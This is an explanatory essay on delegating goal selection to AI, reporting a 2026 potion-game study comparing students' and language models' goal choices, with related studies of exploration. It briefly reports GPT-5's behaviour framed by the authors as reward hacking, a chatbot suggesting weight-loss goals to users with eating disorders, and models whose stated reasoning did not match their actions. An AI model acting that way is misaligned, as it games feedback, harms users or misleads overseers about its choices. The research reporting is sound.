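# Letting AI agents choose goals for people in personal life, science and policy

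## What it means for a model to choose a goal

Goal selection means deciding which outcome to pursue, as distinct from working out how to reach one already chosen. People have always shared this work with parents, doctors, teachers and elected officials. More recently they have begun to share it with language models, programs that learn from very large amounts of text to reply to what a user types (the prompt). People now prompt them for advice on what to change in their lives, research groups build systems that pick the next question to study, and some public bodies use models to look for rules worth changing. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (Molinaro, August and colleagues, 2026) describes a move from asking AI to complete tasks to asking it which tasks to take on, and mentions choosing a career or a spouse among the decisions at stake.

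People who debate this practice often confuse the question of whether models choose the goals that people would choose with the question of whether models should choose goals at all. Answering the first doesn't settle the second. Someone might have good reason to choose alone even if a model would match their choices perfectly, and a model's choice could be worth hearing because it differs from theirs.

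### Goals and means

Aristotle held that people deliberate only about means. In the third book of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, he gives the example of a doctor, who assumes the goal of healing and reasons backwards from it to a first step. Wallace and Kiesewetter (2024), in *Practical Reason*, trace a similar modern view to David Hume, who called reason the slave of the passions. The sociologist Max Weber called it *Zweckrationalität*, the rational choice of means to ends that human psychology supplies.

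It is hard to divide the work so that a person supplies the end and a machine finds the means, because people's ends are seldom precise enough to use at first. Wallace and Kiesewetter give the examples of career success and loyalty to friends, which people can want while having only a vague idea of what they would have to do. Nobody can search for the means to such an end, or rank possible outcomes by it, until somebody has made it more precise.

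When a user asks a model to "help me get fit", the model has to decide what "fit" means before it can plan anything. If it picks weight loss, the plan will cut food. If it picks strength, the plan will probably add food, and if it picks sleep, the plan may not involve the gym. A model that opens its reply with a twelve-week schedule for losing five kilograms has chosen a goal as part of what looks like planning, and a user who skips ahead to week one may never notice that there was a decision to make.

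A rough way to tell a choice of goals from a choice of means is to compare how success would be measured under each plan. Two plans for losing five kilograms, one based on running and the other on smaller meals, are both measured by body weight, so choosing between them is a choice of means. Choosing between a weight plan and a strength plan is a choice of goals, because success is measured differently and a person can succeed at one while failing at the other. The test is only rough because a goal can also be a means to a larger goal. If someone wants to get fit to keep up with a grandchild, all three plans are possible ways to do that. The answer to "who set the goal?" therefore depends on which level of goal is meant.

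The choice of goal can do harm even when the plan for reaching it is competent. Molinaro and colleagues cite Tessa, a wellness chatbot that the US National Eating Disorders Association had to suspend after it began suggesting weight-loss goals to users with eating disorders. The same goals might have suited many other users.

People disagree about how to reason about a vague end. Wallace and Kiesewetter concede that such reasoning has no straightforward criteria for success, which encourages the assumption, common in the social sciences, that nobody can reason about final ends at all. They reply that people do have to clarify their largest aims somehow, and that doing so is partly a way of finding out what they value. For example, someone who works out that by "fit" they mean "able to carry my own luggage at seventy" has learnt something about what they value.

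### Goal setting as a separate ability

Psychologists distinguish setting goals from skill in reaching them. People and animals explore, practise and play even without external rewards, and researchers call the drive behind this intrinsic motivation. Humans also invent goals and reward themselves for reaching them. *Latent Learning Progress Drives Autonomous Goal Selection in Human Reinforcement Learning* (2024), by Molinaro, Colas and colleagues, calls this behaviour autotelic, from the Greek *auto* (self) and *telos* (end or goal). *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2020), by Colas, Karch and colleagues, applies the term to artificial agents that generate their own goals and learning signals.

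Researchers have learned less from experiments about how people choose goals than one might expect, because the experimenter usually assigns the goal and measures what follows. When people can choose, they tend to pick activities that match their current skill and favour those at which they are improving, though individuals differ in how they choose. Most tests of language models also set the task in advance, so a model can get top scores on all such tests without its makers knowing what goal it would choose if given the choice. The potion-brewing experiment in the 2026 paper addresses this gap.

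Psychologists sometimes define a goal as a mental representation of a future object that the organism *is committed to* approaching. Under this definition, a chatbot that proposes strength training supplies only the representation. The commitment has to come from the person, who may realize a few weeks into training that they don't have it.

### Four degrees of delegation

A person who delegates a decision lets another party make it for them. When the decision is which goal to pursue, they can hand over more or less of it.

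| Degree | What happens after "help me get fit" | What the person still decides |
|---|---|---|
| Suggesting | The model offers weight loss, strength and better sleep as possible aims. | Which to pursue, if any |
| Ranking | The person adds that "fit" could mean losing weight, sleeping better or running ten kilometres. The model puts sleep first. | What goes on the list, and whether to accept the order |
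| Filling in | The person adds nothing. The model takes "fit" to mean weight loss and writes a plan for that. | Whether to follow the plan |
| Picking and acting | The model settles on weight loss, books exercise classes and changes the weekly grocery order. | Whether to step in |

Only the last row needs an AI agent, which is a language model that uses tools such as a browser or a code runner to take a series of actions with little step-by-step direction. The other three can happen in an ordinary chat window. Suggesting is mostly harmless, but a person is unlikely to pick an aim that the model left off its list and that they had not thought of themselves. Filling in is the easiest to miss, because the user judges the plan without seeing the other aims the model could have chosen.

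These degrees differ from the better-known scales of AI autonomy. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines autonomy as the extent to which developers design an agent to operate without its user's involvement, and grades it by whether the user acts as an operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. The paper compares the levels using the same request, for help in understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since 2022. An agent could work on that request unsupervised for hours and still be pursuing a goal that its user set, while a chatbot with no tools could talk someone into a new goal in one reply.

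Even so, the agent selects some goals in their example. At the level where the user acts as a consultant, the agent draws up a plan that includes formulating research questions. Deciding which questions count as understanding the economic impact, such as those about wages, productivity or who loses a job, is a large part of what the user wanted to know, and the agent presents it as a step to approve. *Agentic AI Autonomy Assessment* (2026), which deals with supply chains, treats who generates and structures the work as a central dimension of autonomy, alongside who carries it out.

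*Levels of Delegation and Levels of Help for Agents with Adjustable Autonomy* (Falcone and Castelfranchi, 1999) defines a task as an action paired with the result it should bring about. In closed delegation, the client specifies the task completely, such as putting a gym session in the calendar for Tuesday at six. In open delegation, the client leaves part of the task unspecified, perhaps naming only the result, and the helper decides the rest. The paper also grades helpers by how far they depart from the request. A literal helper does exactly the task, an "overhelper" does the task and more, and a critical helper keeps the result but changes the method. A "hyper-critical" helper departs furthest, dropping the original task to serve an interest the client had not considered, as when a person asks for a weight-loss plan and gets help with their insomnia. Falcone and Castelfranchi see a trade-off,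 because a helper that is better at solving problems and choosing between alternatives is also more likely to deliver something the client did not expect. They assume a helper with no goals of its own, so this conflict arises even when the helper is only trying to help.

More recent definitions of delegation emphasize authority. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) defines it as including a transfer of authority and responsibility, clear boundaries and "clarity of intent". Clarity of intent is hard to achieve when the person has left the intent open. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) separates the origin of a goal from the power to cancel it. On its definitions, an agent remains a delegate as long as somebody keeps the authority to revoke or override its goals. An agent whose owner wrote all its goals but then gave up that authority counts as autonomous. In the fitness example, a person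 who never chose weight loss but can call it off has therefore kept meaningful authority over the goal. How much authority they have in practice depends on whether they notice the grocery order.

### Similarity and competence

People who let someone else choose a goal for them usually do so for one of two reasons. The first is similarity, where they expect the delegate to choose as they would, as when someone lets a sister order for them in a restaurant. The second is competence, where they expect the delegate to choose better than they would, as when a patient lets a cardiologist decide that they should work on blood pressure rather than weight. Falcone and Castelfranchi draw a related distinction between delegating what one could do oneself and delegating because one lacks the knowledge or expertise.

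The two reasons for letting a model choose a person's goals are that it chooses as people do and that it chooses better. These reasons conflict, because a model that chooses better than a person must sometimes choose differently. Evidence that models and people select different goals therefore weakens the first reason but does not settle the second. Molinaro and colleagues write that matching human goal selection is not always desirable, and that the danger is in ignoring how far models and people diverge and in which contexts.

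A delegate's competence at choosing means can be judged by whether the plan worked, but philosophers disagree about whether an independent standard exists for goals. As Wallace and Kiesewetter describe them, internalists hold that people have reason to do something only if it connects with a motive they already have. If so, a delegate can choose a better goal than the person would only by understanding that person's motives and circumstances better than they do, and competence becomes a demanding form of similarity. Externalists think some things are worth choosing whatever a person wants, so a delegate could be right even when its choice goes against all of that person's inclinations.

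Many who think reason serves existing desires count only the desires a person would still have if they were calm and well informed. On this view, perhaps the most defensible argument that a language model is competent to choose a goal is that it knows more physiology than the user, so it may pick the goal the user would pick with the same knowledge. This is hard to check because the well-informed user is hypothetical. Having the model think longer does not help much either. Chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, often improves performance on tasks that have a right answer, but "help me get fit" has no right answer until someone chooses a specific aim.

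### Three kinds of similarity

Saying that a model chooses goals as people do can mean several things. Suppose that Ruth, Tomas and Ines all want to get fit. Ruth has in mind being able to run 2 kilometres by summer, Tomas 4 and Ines 12. A model that receives the same request from each of them sets a target of 6 kilometres every time, which is the average of their three distances.

This model has average similarity because its typical choice exactly matches the typical human choice. It lacks distributional similarity because its repeated choices don't vary the way choices vary across people. It also lacks individual similarity because it doesn't choose what a particular person would choose. Its choice of 6 is triple Ruth's target and half of Ines's, and nobody in the group wanted it.

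A model can match the distribution of people's goals without matching each person's own goal. Suppose it assigns 12 kilometres to Ruth, 2 to Tomas and 4 to Ines. These are the three numbers they had in mind, so the distribution matches exactly, but each person has someone else's goal. The average miss has grown from 4 kilometres to 6.7.

Now suppose the model assigns targets of 5, 7 and 15 kilometres. The average and every target are wrong by the same 3 kilometres, so anyone who spots the pattern can correct them all at once. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) makes this point about "digital twins", language models that researchers set up to answer as particular people. The twins' predictions can match a population in aggregate while containing no information about its individual members. They can also have a consistent bias but still rank the members correctly,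 in which case researchers can use a sample of real human answers to correct the bias.

Because a twin can pass at one level and fail at another, *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026) advises researchers to name the level they have tested. The choice of measure matters as well. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025), which covers 19 studies of people and their twins, scores individual accuracy as

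accuracy = 1 − (average absolute gap between person and twin) / (range of the scale).

If a person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, the score is 1 − 1/6, or 0.833. The formula makes high scores easy to get. A twin that always answered 4, the midpoint, would never miss by more than 3, so it would never score below 0.5. The same studies also divide the spread of the twins' answers by the spread of the people's answers. A ratio below 1 means that the twins' answers vary too little. The model that told everyone to run 6 kilometres would have a ratio of zero.

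The kind of similarity a model needs depends on its use. An assistant that acts for Ruth needs to match Ruth. A ministry that wants to know how the public would receive a new rule needs a model that reproduces the distribution of public responses, even if it doesn't match individuals. Molinaro and colleagues warn that a model that reproduces only the middle of the population will erase minorities and polarised groups. Matching the average alone is enough for little more than a default setting that people can easily change.

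People usually try to move a model's answers from the average towards the individual with a persona prompt, which tells the model to answer as a particular kind of person. This can bring its answers closer to those of the group described, but a group contains many people. Ruth and Ines may both be 34-year-old nurses from the same town, and a prompt that gave only those details would not distinguish between them.

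## A potion-brewing game that compared people's goals with models'

For their 2024 study of human learners, Molinaro and colleagues built an online potion-brewing game that didn't assign players a goal, so that they could see which goals people chose. For the 2026 paper, they turned the game into text and had five language models play it. Most of the people tried to learn how to make every potion, while most of the models settled on one potion and kept choosing it until the game ended.

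### How the game works

The player is an alchemist's apprentice with a list of six potions. On each turn, the player chooses a goal, which is a potion to make, and then picks ingredients one at a time. A flask fills up if the ingredients are right and in the right order, and otherwise stays empty. The recipes never change, and the player has to discover them by trial and error.

Four of the potions need two ingredients each, and two potions need four. The player picks from a set of four ingredients and can use each only once, so there are 4 × 3 = 12 possible recipes for a two-ingredient potion and 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 for a four-ingredient one. A blind guess works about 8% of the time for a two-ingredient potion and about 4% for a four-ingredient one.

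Some recipes share hidden parts. Suppose frog then mushrooms makes a red potion, and horseshoe then butterfly makes a blue one. The game also lists a short potion made by combining a finished red flask with a finished blue one. One of the two long potions uses frog, mushrooms, horseshoe and butterfly, in that order, so a player who spots the pattern can write down its recipe without guessing. The red and blue recipes don't help with the other long potion, which has a different order.

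The game starts with 12 practice turns on which the computer assigns the potion. Players then choose a potion themselves on each of 144 turns, split into six blocks of 24. In a surprise test afterwards, the computer asks for each of the six potions four times without revealing whether the answer is right. It does the same for two potions that players have never seen. The recipes for these two are the halves of the second long recipe, so anyone who has learned that recipe could work them out.

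The game includes the test because success on the free-choice turns depends on which potions a player chose. A player who solved a potion on the first free turn and then repeated it 143 times would score 100% for that phase while knowing only one recipe.

The human players were 175 students at the University of California, Berkeley, who received course credit for taking part. They got no reward for filling a flask, and nobody asked them to learn the recipes. The instructions said only that they could make the same potion again or choose a different one, so any effort they put into learning came largely from their own interest.

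The five models were GPT-5 from OpenAI, Gemini 2.5 Pro from Google, Claude Sonnet 4.5 from Anthropic, Qwen3 32B, and Centaur, which was trained on data from psychology experiments. Each played the game 50 times. Every prompt contained the rules and a record of all earlier turns, so the models, unlike the students, didn't have to remember what they had tried.

### What guided people's choices

If people favour activities at which they are improving, their choices should follow their rate of improvement, which researchers call learning progress. But people can make progress that their results don't show. Someone trying every combination on a bicycle lock fails until the last attempt, so their measured progress stays at zero even though each failure brings them closer to opening it.

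Molinaro and colleagues proposed that people also keep track of this hidden kind of progress, which they call latent learning progress (LLP). In the potion game they define it, for a potion the player hasn't yet made, as

LLP = 1 − (number of different recipes tried) / (number of possible recipes)

and set it to zero once the player has succeeded. The name is a little confusing, because the number falls as the player gets closer. Someone who has tried 9 of the 12 possible recipes for a short potion has an LLP of 0.25, meaning that a quarter of the search remains.

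To test the idea, they assumed that the chance of choosing a potion is proportional to

exp(a × performance + b × LLP)

where performance is the player's running estimate of how often they succeed with that potion, and *a* and *b* are weights fitted to each player's choices. They then compared this formula with rivals that used performance alone, ordinary learning progress, or the links between recipes. The version with performance and LLP explained people's choices best, with 63% of the weight across participants. A version that added the links between recipes took another 22%, and the one with ordinary learning progress took 12%.

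Both weights were negative on average, meaning that people favoured potions they had not mastered and, among those, the ones they were closest to solving. In the group that learned best, the average weight on LLP was −3.17. At that weight, a player who had performed equally well on two potions, but had tried 10 of the 12 recipes for one and 2 of the 12 for the other, would be about eight times as likely to choose the first as the second.

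A statistical analysis sorted the students into four groups by how they played. The largest, with 75 people, learned quickly and got 86% of the test right. A second group of 53 struggled with the long potions but kept choosing them. Another 39 switched often and learned little. The last eight found a few potions they could make and stayed with them. One student who played this way explained, "I used the one that let me win each time." This group was right 67% of the time when choosing freely and 46% of the time on the test.

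### What the models chose

GPT-5 showed the same pattern as those eight students, but more strongly. In a typical run, it found a recipe that worked and then repeated it. It was right on 87% of its free-choice turns, compared with 40% for people. On the test, it was right 22% of the time, compared with 64% for people.

Molinaro and colleagues measure how widely a player spreads their choices by goal entropy. If *p* is the share of turns on which the player chose a given potion, then

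goal entropy = −Σ *p* ln *p*

with the sum running over the six potions. The number is zero for a player who always chooses the same potion. It is highest for a player who chooses all six equally often, when each *p* is 1/6 and the sum comes to ln 6, or 1.79. Now take a player who chooses one potion on 98% of turns and divides the other 2% equally among the remaining five. The favourite contributes 0.98 × 0.020 = 0.02 and each of the others 0.004 × 5.52 = 0.022, for a total of about 0.13. People averaged 1.67, close to the maximum. GPT-5 averaged 0.12, which corresponds to choosing something other than its favourite on about three of the 144 turns.

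Entropy ignores the order of choices. A student who practises each potion for 24 turns in a row and one who rotates through all six both score 1.79. The paper therefore also reports how often a player chose the same potion twice in a row. The first student would do this 97% of the time and the second never would. People did it on 54% of turns, while GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did it on more than 93%.

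The table gives people's averages and shows how each model's typical score compared with theirs. "Similar" means a statistical test found no significant difference, which doesn't show that the scores were the same.

| Measure | People | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Qwen3 32B | Centaur |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct on free-choice turns | 0.40 | higher | higher | lower | higher | lower |
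| Correct at test, familiar potions | 0.64 | lower | higher | lower | lower | lower |
| Share of short potions chosen | 0.61 | higher | similar | higher | higher | similar |
| Same potion as the turn before | 0.54 | higher | similar | higher | higher | lower |
| Goal entropy | 1.67 | lower | lower | lower | lower | lower |

All five models spread their choices across goals less than people did. Every one of GPT-5's 50 runs had lower goal entropy than 174 of the 175 students, and the same was true of Claude's and Qwen3's runs. The remaining student was as focused on a single goal as these three models were.

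GPT-5 therefore lacks two of the kinds of similarity that matter in delegation. It lacks average similarity because its typical choice is far from the typical student's. It lacks distributional similarity because it always plays a style that only a few people adopt. As another check, Molinaro and colleagues combined the measures into a single distance between players. The models' runs were further from the nearest human than people were from one another.

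Four of the six potions are short, so a player choosing at random would pick a short one on 67% of turns. People picked a short one on 61% of turns, so they leaned slightly towards the harder goals.

Claude's results need a different explanation from GPT-5's. Claude was right on only 7% of free-choice turns, so it was mostly repeating a potion that it couldn't make. It seems to have chosen that potion for its place in the list. When the researchers removed the randomness from its answers, it chose the top potion most often in all 50 runs. Its slightly higher share of short potions may therefore reflect list order more than difficulty.

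An earlier version of the paper described this first-option bias as common to all the models it tested, but the fuller results are more mixed. Centaur's favourites came earlier in the list than people's did, while Qwen3's came later. For GPT-5 and Gemini, the typical position did not differ significantly from people's, but the spread of positions did. Every list has an order, so even a weak effect of position matters when someone asks a model to choose among goals, and shuffling the list is an easy precaution.

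Molinaro and colleagues see GPT-5's gap between the two phases as a sign of reward hacking, which means getting feedback that signals success without doing what that feedback was meant to encourage. The label fits if the full flask was there to encourage learning, but less well if making potions was the whole point, and the prompt didn't make clear which it was. The models also had no bonus to collect. It is safer to say that GPT-5 chose goals as if a full flask were worth having for its own sake, while most people chose as if it mainly showed that they had finished with that potion for now.

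### The partial exception

Gemini 2.5 Pro did much better than the other models. It was right on 70% of free-choice turns and 99% of the time in the test, so it had learned practically every recipe it could choose. It picked short potions on 62% of turns and repeated the previous potion on 53%, both close to the rates for people. Like many students, it also went through all six potions in a fixed order, as if to practise them. People completed about two such cycles on average and Gemini about one and a half, while GPT-5, Claude and Qwen3 completed none.

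On four of the nine measures in the paper, neither Gemini's typical score nor the spread of its scores differed significantly from people's. The four were the share of short potions, repetition, cycles and success with the two unseen potions, which almost everyone found hard (people got 15% right).

Gemini didn't reproduce the range of human players. About one student in five learned very little, but almost no Gemini run learned so little. Gemini's goal entropy was also lower than people's. It would be a reasonable stand-in for a good student, but fifty runs of it would represent a class poorly.

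Gemini also searched for recipes no more like a human than the other models did. Students often worked through the ingredients by their position on the screen, first with second, then first with third, and so on, which meant they didn't have to remember every failure. They did this about 16 times per game on average, and all the models did it far less. A player with a complete record of past turns has little need to search this way, so the difference probably reflects memory more than which goals players prefer.

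### Changing the prompt, the wording and the screen

A model's behaviour can depend heavily on the prompt, so the researchers reran the game under several conditions to see whether the differences would go away. In one, they asked the model to reason step by step before each choice. In another, they gave it a persona prompt describing it as a university student taking part in a psychology study for course credit. They also rewrote the game twice with the same hidden structure. One version replaced potions with acrobatic moves and ingredients with actions such as "tuck" and "arch". The other used invented words, so players made a "dax" out of "blickets".

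The table shows some of the results. Its last three columns give the share of short goals, the share of turns that repeated the previous goal, and goal entropy.

| Player and condition | Correct, free choice | Correct, test | Short goals | Repeats | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, original game | 0.40 | 0.64 | 0.61 | 0.54 | 1.67 |
| GPT-5, step by step | 0.99 | 0.32 | 0.88 | 0.98 | 0.04 |
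| GPT-5, student persona | 0.88 | 0.23 | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.08 |
| GPT-5, acrobatics | 0.95 | 0.25 | 0.86 | 0.99 | 0.00 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, step by step | 0.79 | 1.00 | 0.58 | 0.30 | 1.70 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, student persona | 0.77 | 0.98 | 0.55 | 0.33 | 1.56 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, acrobatics | 0.59 | 0.96 | 0.56 | 0.60 | 1.02 |
| Qwen3 32B, step by step | 0.85 | 0.38 | 0.85 | 0.69 | 0.73 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, acrobatics | 0.45 | 0.36 | 0.67 | 0.96 | 0.07 |
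| Centaur, acrobatics | 0.31 | 0.14 | 0.72 | 0.39 | 1.19 |

GPT-5 hardly changed. Telling it to reason step by step made it better at the potion it had chosen and, if anything, less likely to choose another. The same instruction raised Gemini's goal entropy to the human level but reduced its repetition to well below that of people, because Gemini now moved quickly from one solved potion to the next. The student persona had a similar effect, and Gemini went through more than ten full cycles per game, compared with two for the human students.

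Step-by-step reasoning changed Qwen3's results more than GPT-5's, though Qwen3 remained far from the human average. Claude's success on free-choice turns rose from 7% in the potion game to 45% in the acrobatics version. The paper concludes that wording has little impact overall. That is fair for goal choice, since Claude still repeated itself on 96% of turns, but its weak performance in the potion game seems to have depended a good deal on how the game was described.

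One objection to the main result is that GPT-5 played with its reasoning effort set to "minimal", whereas people who use it for a serious decision may well let it think for longer. The step-by-step prompt partly answers this. The earlier version of the paper reported a stronger test, in which the researchers both changed the prompt and raised GPT-5's reasoning budget. More thinking helped GPT-5 work out recipes, raising its score on the surprise test to 61%, about the same as people's average. But its choices of goal stayed largely the same, so it was not much more inclined to look for recipes.

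Another objection is that the students saw a game while the models read a description of one. The researchers argue that the text version should favour the models, since they usually work in text. As a further check, they rebuilt the original website and gave the address to GPT-5.4, a later OpenAI model that can operate a browser. It read the students' instructions and played the game on screen by clicking on the potions.

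GPT-5.4's choices were no closer to people's. It chose short potions on 93% of turns, repeated the previous potion on 84%, and had a goal entropy of 0.30. It was right on only 27% of free-choice turns and 18% of the time in the test. GPT-5 had stayed with recipes that worked, but GPT-5.4 tended to repeat the same potion and ingredients whether they worked or not. These results are hard to interpret because a model that misreads a picture of a flask can't tell success from failure, and the researchers acknowledge that poor vision could produce differences unrelated to goals. The run shows that the text format is not the sole cause of the gap between models and people, but it's weak evidence about what GPT-5.4 would choose if it could see the game perfectly.

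The researchers also tried to make the models more forgetful by showing them only the last 12, 24, 48 or 120 of the game's 188 turns. Most models learned less, but their choices of goal barely changed, and they made even less use of the students' orderly way of testing recipes. The researchers note that cutting off the record is a crude imitation of human memory, since people forget gradually and don't lose everything before a certain turn.

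### A second game, about sticking with a goal

All of these variations keep the structure of the potion game. To see whether the differences extended further, Molinaro and colleagues used a fishing game that Holton and colleagues designed in 2024 to study why people stay with a goal after a better one has appeared. The player fills a net with crab, octopus or fish. On each turn the game offers a quantity of each animal. Choosing the animal already in the net adds to it, while choosing another empties the net and the player starts again. Offers drift and sometimes jump, so abandoning a half-full net is often the better choice.

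People tend to stick with a goal for too long. The researchers measured this with an indifference point, the advantage that abandoning the goal must offer before a player is as likely to switch as to stay. It averaged 3.17 for people, whereas an ideal player's would be zero. Gemini, at 2.49, and Qwen3, at 2.67, were not significantly different from people, while GPT-5 needed a larger advantage, at 4.55. Centaur, at −1.68, abandoned goals too early. Claude abandoned a goal in only 10 of its 40 runs, and only once in each, so the researchers couldn't calculate its indifference point.

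Qwen3 resembled people in its stubbornness but filled fewer nets, averaging 34 to people's 39, partly because it was worse at picking the best alternative after a switch. Gemini filled 39 and was close to people on all three measures the paper reports. However, Holton and colleagues had put their data online, and Molinaro and colleagues say they can't rule out that Gemini trained on it.

The fishing game measures something narrower than the potion game does. Its prompt tells the player to score as many points as possible, so the player chooses only which animal will best serve that goal. The fixed goal also makes it possible to judge who played better. A model that copied people in this game would copy their mistake, which is what a researcher simulating people would need it to do.

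### Newer models and other tests of exploration

The researchers collected most of their data before the companies released their newer models, and they say that later models might behave differently. Apart from the team's run with GPT-5.4, nobody seems to have published a replication of the potion game with 2026 models. Several studies of exploration, meaning how widely an agent searches before settling on something, give some indication of what a replication might find.

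*Large Language Models Think Too Fast To Explore Effectively* (2025), by Pan, Xie and Wilson, compared models with 29,493 human players of Little Alchemy 2, a game in which players combine elements such as water and fire to discover new ones. Within 500 attempts, people found 42 elements on average and GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, found 35. OpenAI's o1, which reasons at length before it answers, found 177. The weaker models mostly tried whatever they were least certain about. People also considered which elements would allow the most new combinations later, which the researchers call empowerment.

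The result for o1 shows that language models do not always explore narrowly. But o1 was pursuing the aim that every player of Little Alchemy 2 has, which is to discover new elements. In the potion game, players may or may not aim for discovery. A model could explore very well when that is its task and still, like GPT-5 in the potion game, not explore when nobody has asked it to.

Longer reasoning doesn't always lead to wider exploration, either. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) tested models that chose which experiments to run next in a biochemical search. Allowing them to reason strengthened their bias against exploring. The researchers had another model rate how strongly each piece of written reasoning expressed an intention to explore. These ratings didn't correlate with two of the three measures of how much the model then explored, the novelty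 and the rarity of the experiments it chose. When the researchers gave the model a tool that estimated its uncertainty, stated intention and action began to agree on all three measures. The mismatch without the tool is worrying for anyone who judges a model's goals by its explanation of them.

Agents can also settle early on one option when the options are other agents. In *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (2026), an agent had 50 rounds to hand work to either of two peers, one better than the other. Over 30 runs, the agents tended to commit to one peer within the first few rounds and keep it to the end, even though it was sometimes the worse one. This looks much like Claude's choice of the potion at the top of the list.

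Training may be part of the cause. *Look Before You Leap* (2026) put agents into simulated environments without giving them a task and measured how much of each environment they found. Qwen3-4B, a small model, covered 28.5% of the checkpoints, but 18.8% after further training that rewarded it for completing tasks. If the same holds for larger models, the training that makes them good at reaching assigned goals could also make them less inclined to explore when they have no goal. A result from one small model is weak evidence for this, though the explanation would fit GPT-5's behaviour.

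Adding randomness would raise a model's goal entropy, but it wouldn't necessarily make its choices more like a person's. *Sampling Is Not Curiosity* (2026) argues that present agents explore "stochastically", by random variation, and that researchers should keep the word "curiosity" for something more demanding. People's choices varied because they solved one potion and moved on to the next, but a model can vary its choices just as much without that learning. In the acrobatics game, for example, Centaur had the highest goal entropy of the five models, at 1.19, but got only 14% of the test right.

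### From the game to real decisions

GPT-5's choice can be defended. It was told that it was playing a game "where you create potions", asked which potion it would like to create, and told after each turn whether the flask had filled. A player who thinks the aim is to fill flasks has good reason to repeat a recipe that works. The students' instructions encouraged exploration slightly more, because they stated that the game would become clearer with practice and that players could switch. GPT-5.4 was also given those instructions and still repeated itself, but it had trouble with the game, so its behavior is only weak evidence that the wording made no difference.

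If this defence is right, GPT-5 made no error, and the finding is about how people and models interpret a task with an unstated goal. The students weren't told to learn the recipes either, but nearly all of them treated the game as something to learn. Most of the models assumed a different goal, and a user who leaves a goal unstated might likewise get a competent answer to a question they didn't mean to ask.

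The game is further from delegation than the paper's examples of careers and spouses suggest, because the models were players choosing for themselves. Nobody asked GPT-5 which potion a student should practise next. It might have given sensible advice, since a model that always picks the first potion for itself wouldn't necessarily tell a user to do the same. The student persona comes closest to choosing on someone's behalf, but it described students in general. No model received information about a particular participant, so the experiment doesn't test how closely a model's goals could match an individual's.

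The game also leaves out much of what makes real goals difficult. It has six options, each with one correct recipe, and a bad choice only wastes a turn. Players never have to invent a goal or live with one for years. Molinaro and colleagues reply that the small set of options makes precise measurement possible, and that potion games have a long history in research on innovation because players, like innovators, combine old discoveries into new ones. They also accept that it is still unclear how far the results carry over to real applications. For now, the experiment is good evidence against assuming that these models choose goals as people do, but much weaker evidence about what the models would choose in any particular part of life.

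A difference from people does not by itself count against a model, as the authors point out. They worry that readers will conclude from the results that language models should never select goals, which would hold back useful applications. They also worry that developers will train models on the published data until the models imitate people in this game, without changing how the models choose goals elsewhere.

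Whether a model's choices are better than people's depends on what the choices are for. GPT-5 filled more than twice as many flasks per turn as the students did, so someone who wanted as many potions as possible would choose it. A school choosing a tutor to decide what its pupils practise might reasonably prefer Gemini, which differed from the typical student mainly by learning more.

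## Goals that models invent when nobody assigns one

The potion game gave its players a list of six goals. Someone who asks a model what to do with a free afternoon gives it no list, so the model has to invent the options. *Mind the Gap* (Lu, Song and colleagues, 2026) compared the ideas that people and GPT-4o produce in that situation.

### Passing the time in a room

The researchers recruited 180 adults online and excluded four who gave meaningless answers, leaving 176. They gave participants a list of ordinary objects and asked them to imagine being in a real room with those objects and having to use them to pass the time. Each participant invented at least three tasks and wrote down a setup, a goal and a way of keeping score for each.

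The study had a 2 × 2 design, in which the researchers varied two features of the room independently and gave each participant one of the four combinations. The fuller room had 32 objects, and the sparser one lacked seven with an obvious use for entertainment, such as dice and a basketball. The list also included either another person or a mannequin, so the researchers could tell whether people were responding to company or just to a human shape.

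Participants also filled in questionnaires about their values and thinking style. The values questionnaire placed them on two scales, one between openness to change and a preference for tradition and security, and the other between self-interest and concern for others. The thinking-style questionnaire placed them on a scale from intuitive to systematic.

GPT-4o did the exercise in two conditions. In the "raw" condition, it received only the instructions. In the "matched" condition, it also received the values and thinking style of one of the 176 participants, so each participant had a counterpart. This persona prompt was much more specific than the one in the potion experiment, which described students in general.

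Software then sorted all 1,718 tasks by theme. People's tasks were a fairly even mix of physical, household and mental activities. In the matched condition, 74% of GPT-4o's tasks were mental or artistic, such as writing or making music.

| Share of tasks | People | GPT-4o, raw | GPT-4o, matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Household and relaxation | 32% | 3% | 5% |
| Music | 1% | 13% | 11% |
| For several players, when another person was in the room | 58% | 29% | 24% |

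When another person was in the room, 83% of participants wrote at least one task for several players, such as a guessing game or a pillow fight. GPT-4o usually left the other person out, and its tasks were slightly less sociable when it was given a profile.

People's values did show in the tasks they invented. People who were more open to change wrote tasks that independent raters found more novel (p = 0.017) and more fun (p = 0.022). Their degree of self-interest made no difference. Lu and colleagues conclude that describing someone's values in a prompt is no substitute for having values that regulate one's choices.

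The figures show only that the profiles didn't bring GPT-4o's typical task closer to the typical human one. The paper doesn't report how well each task suited the person whose profile the model had received, so individual similarity remains largely untested. Even if the tasks involved too much music overall, the most adventurous ideas could still have gone to the most adventurous people.

### More fun, according to the raters

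In a second experiment, 75 people rated the tasks without knowing which came from a model. They found GPT-4o's tasks more mentally demanding, less physically demanding, more novel and more fun than the human ones, though the evidence was stronger for novelty than for fun.

This result suggests that not every divergence from people is a defect. Someone who asks for ideas on a dull afternoon presumably wants some they wouldn't have thought of alone, and a model that matched the human distribution would often suggest tidying up or resting. But a researcher simulating how people spend an evening needs those ordinary suggestions. Lu and colleagues recognise this tension between making a model good at creative work and making it mirror ordinary life. They suspect that companies push models towards creative work by training them on what human raters find helpful or engaging. That is plausible, but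 their study didn't test it.

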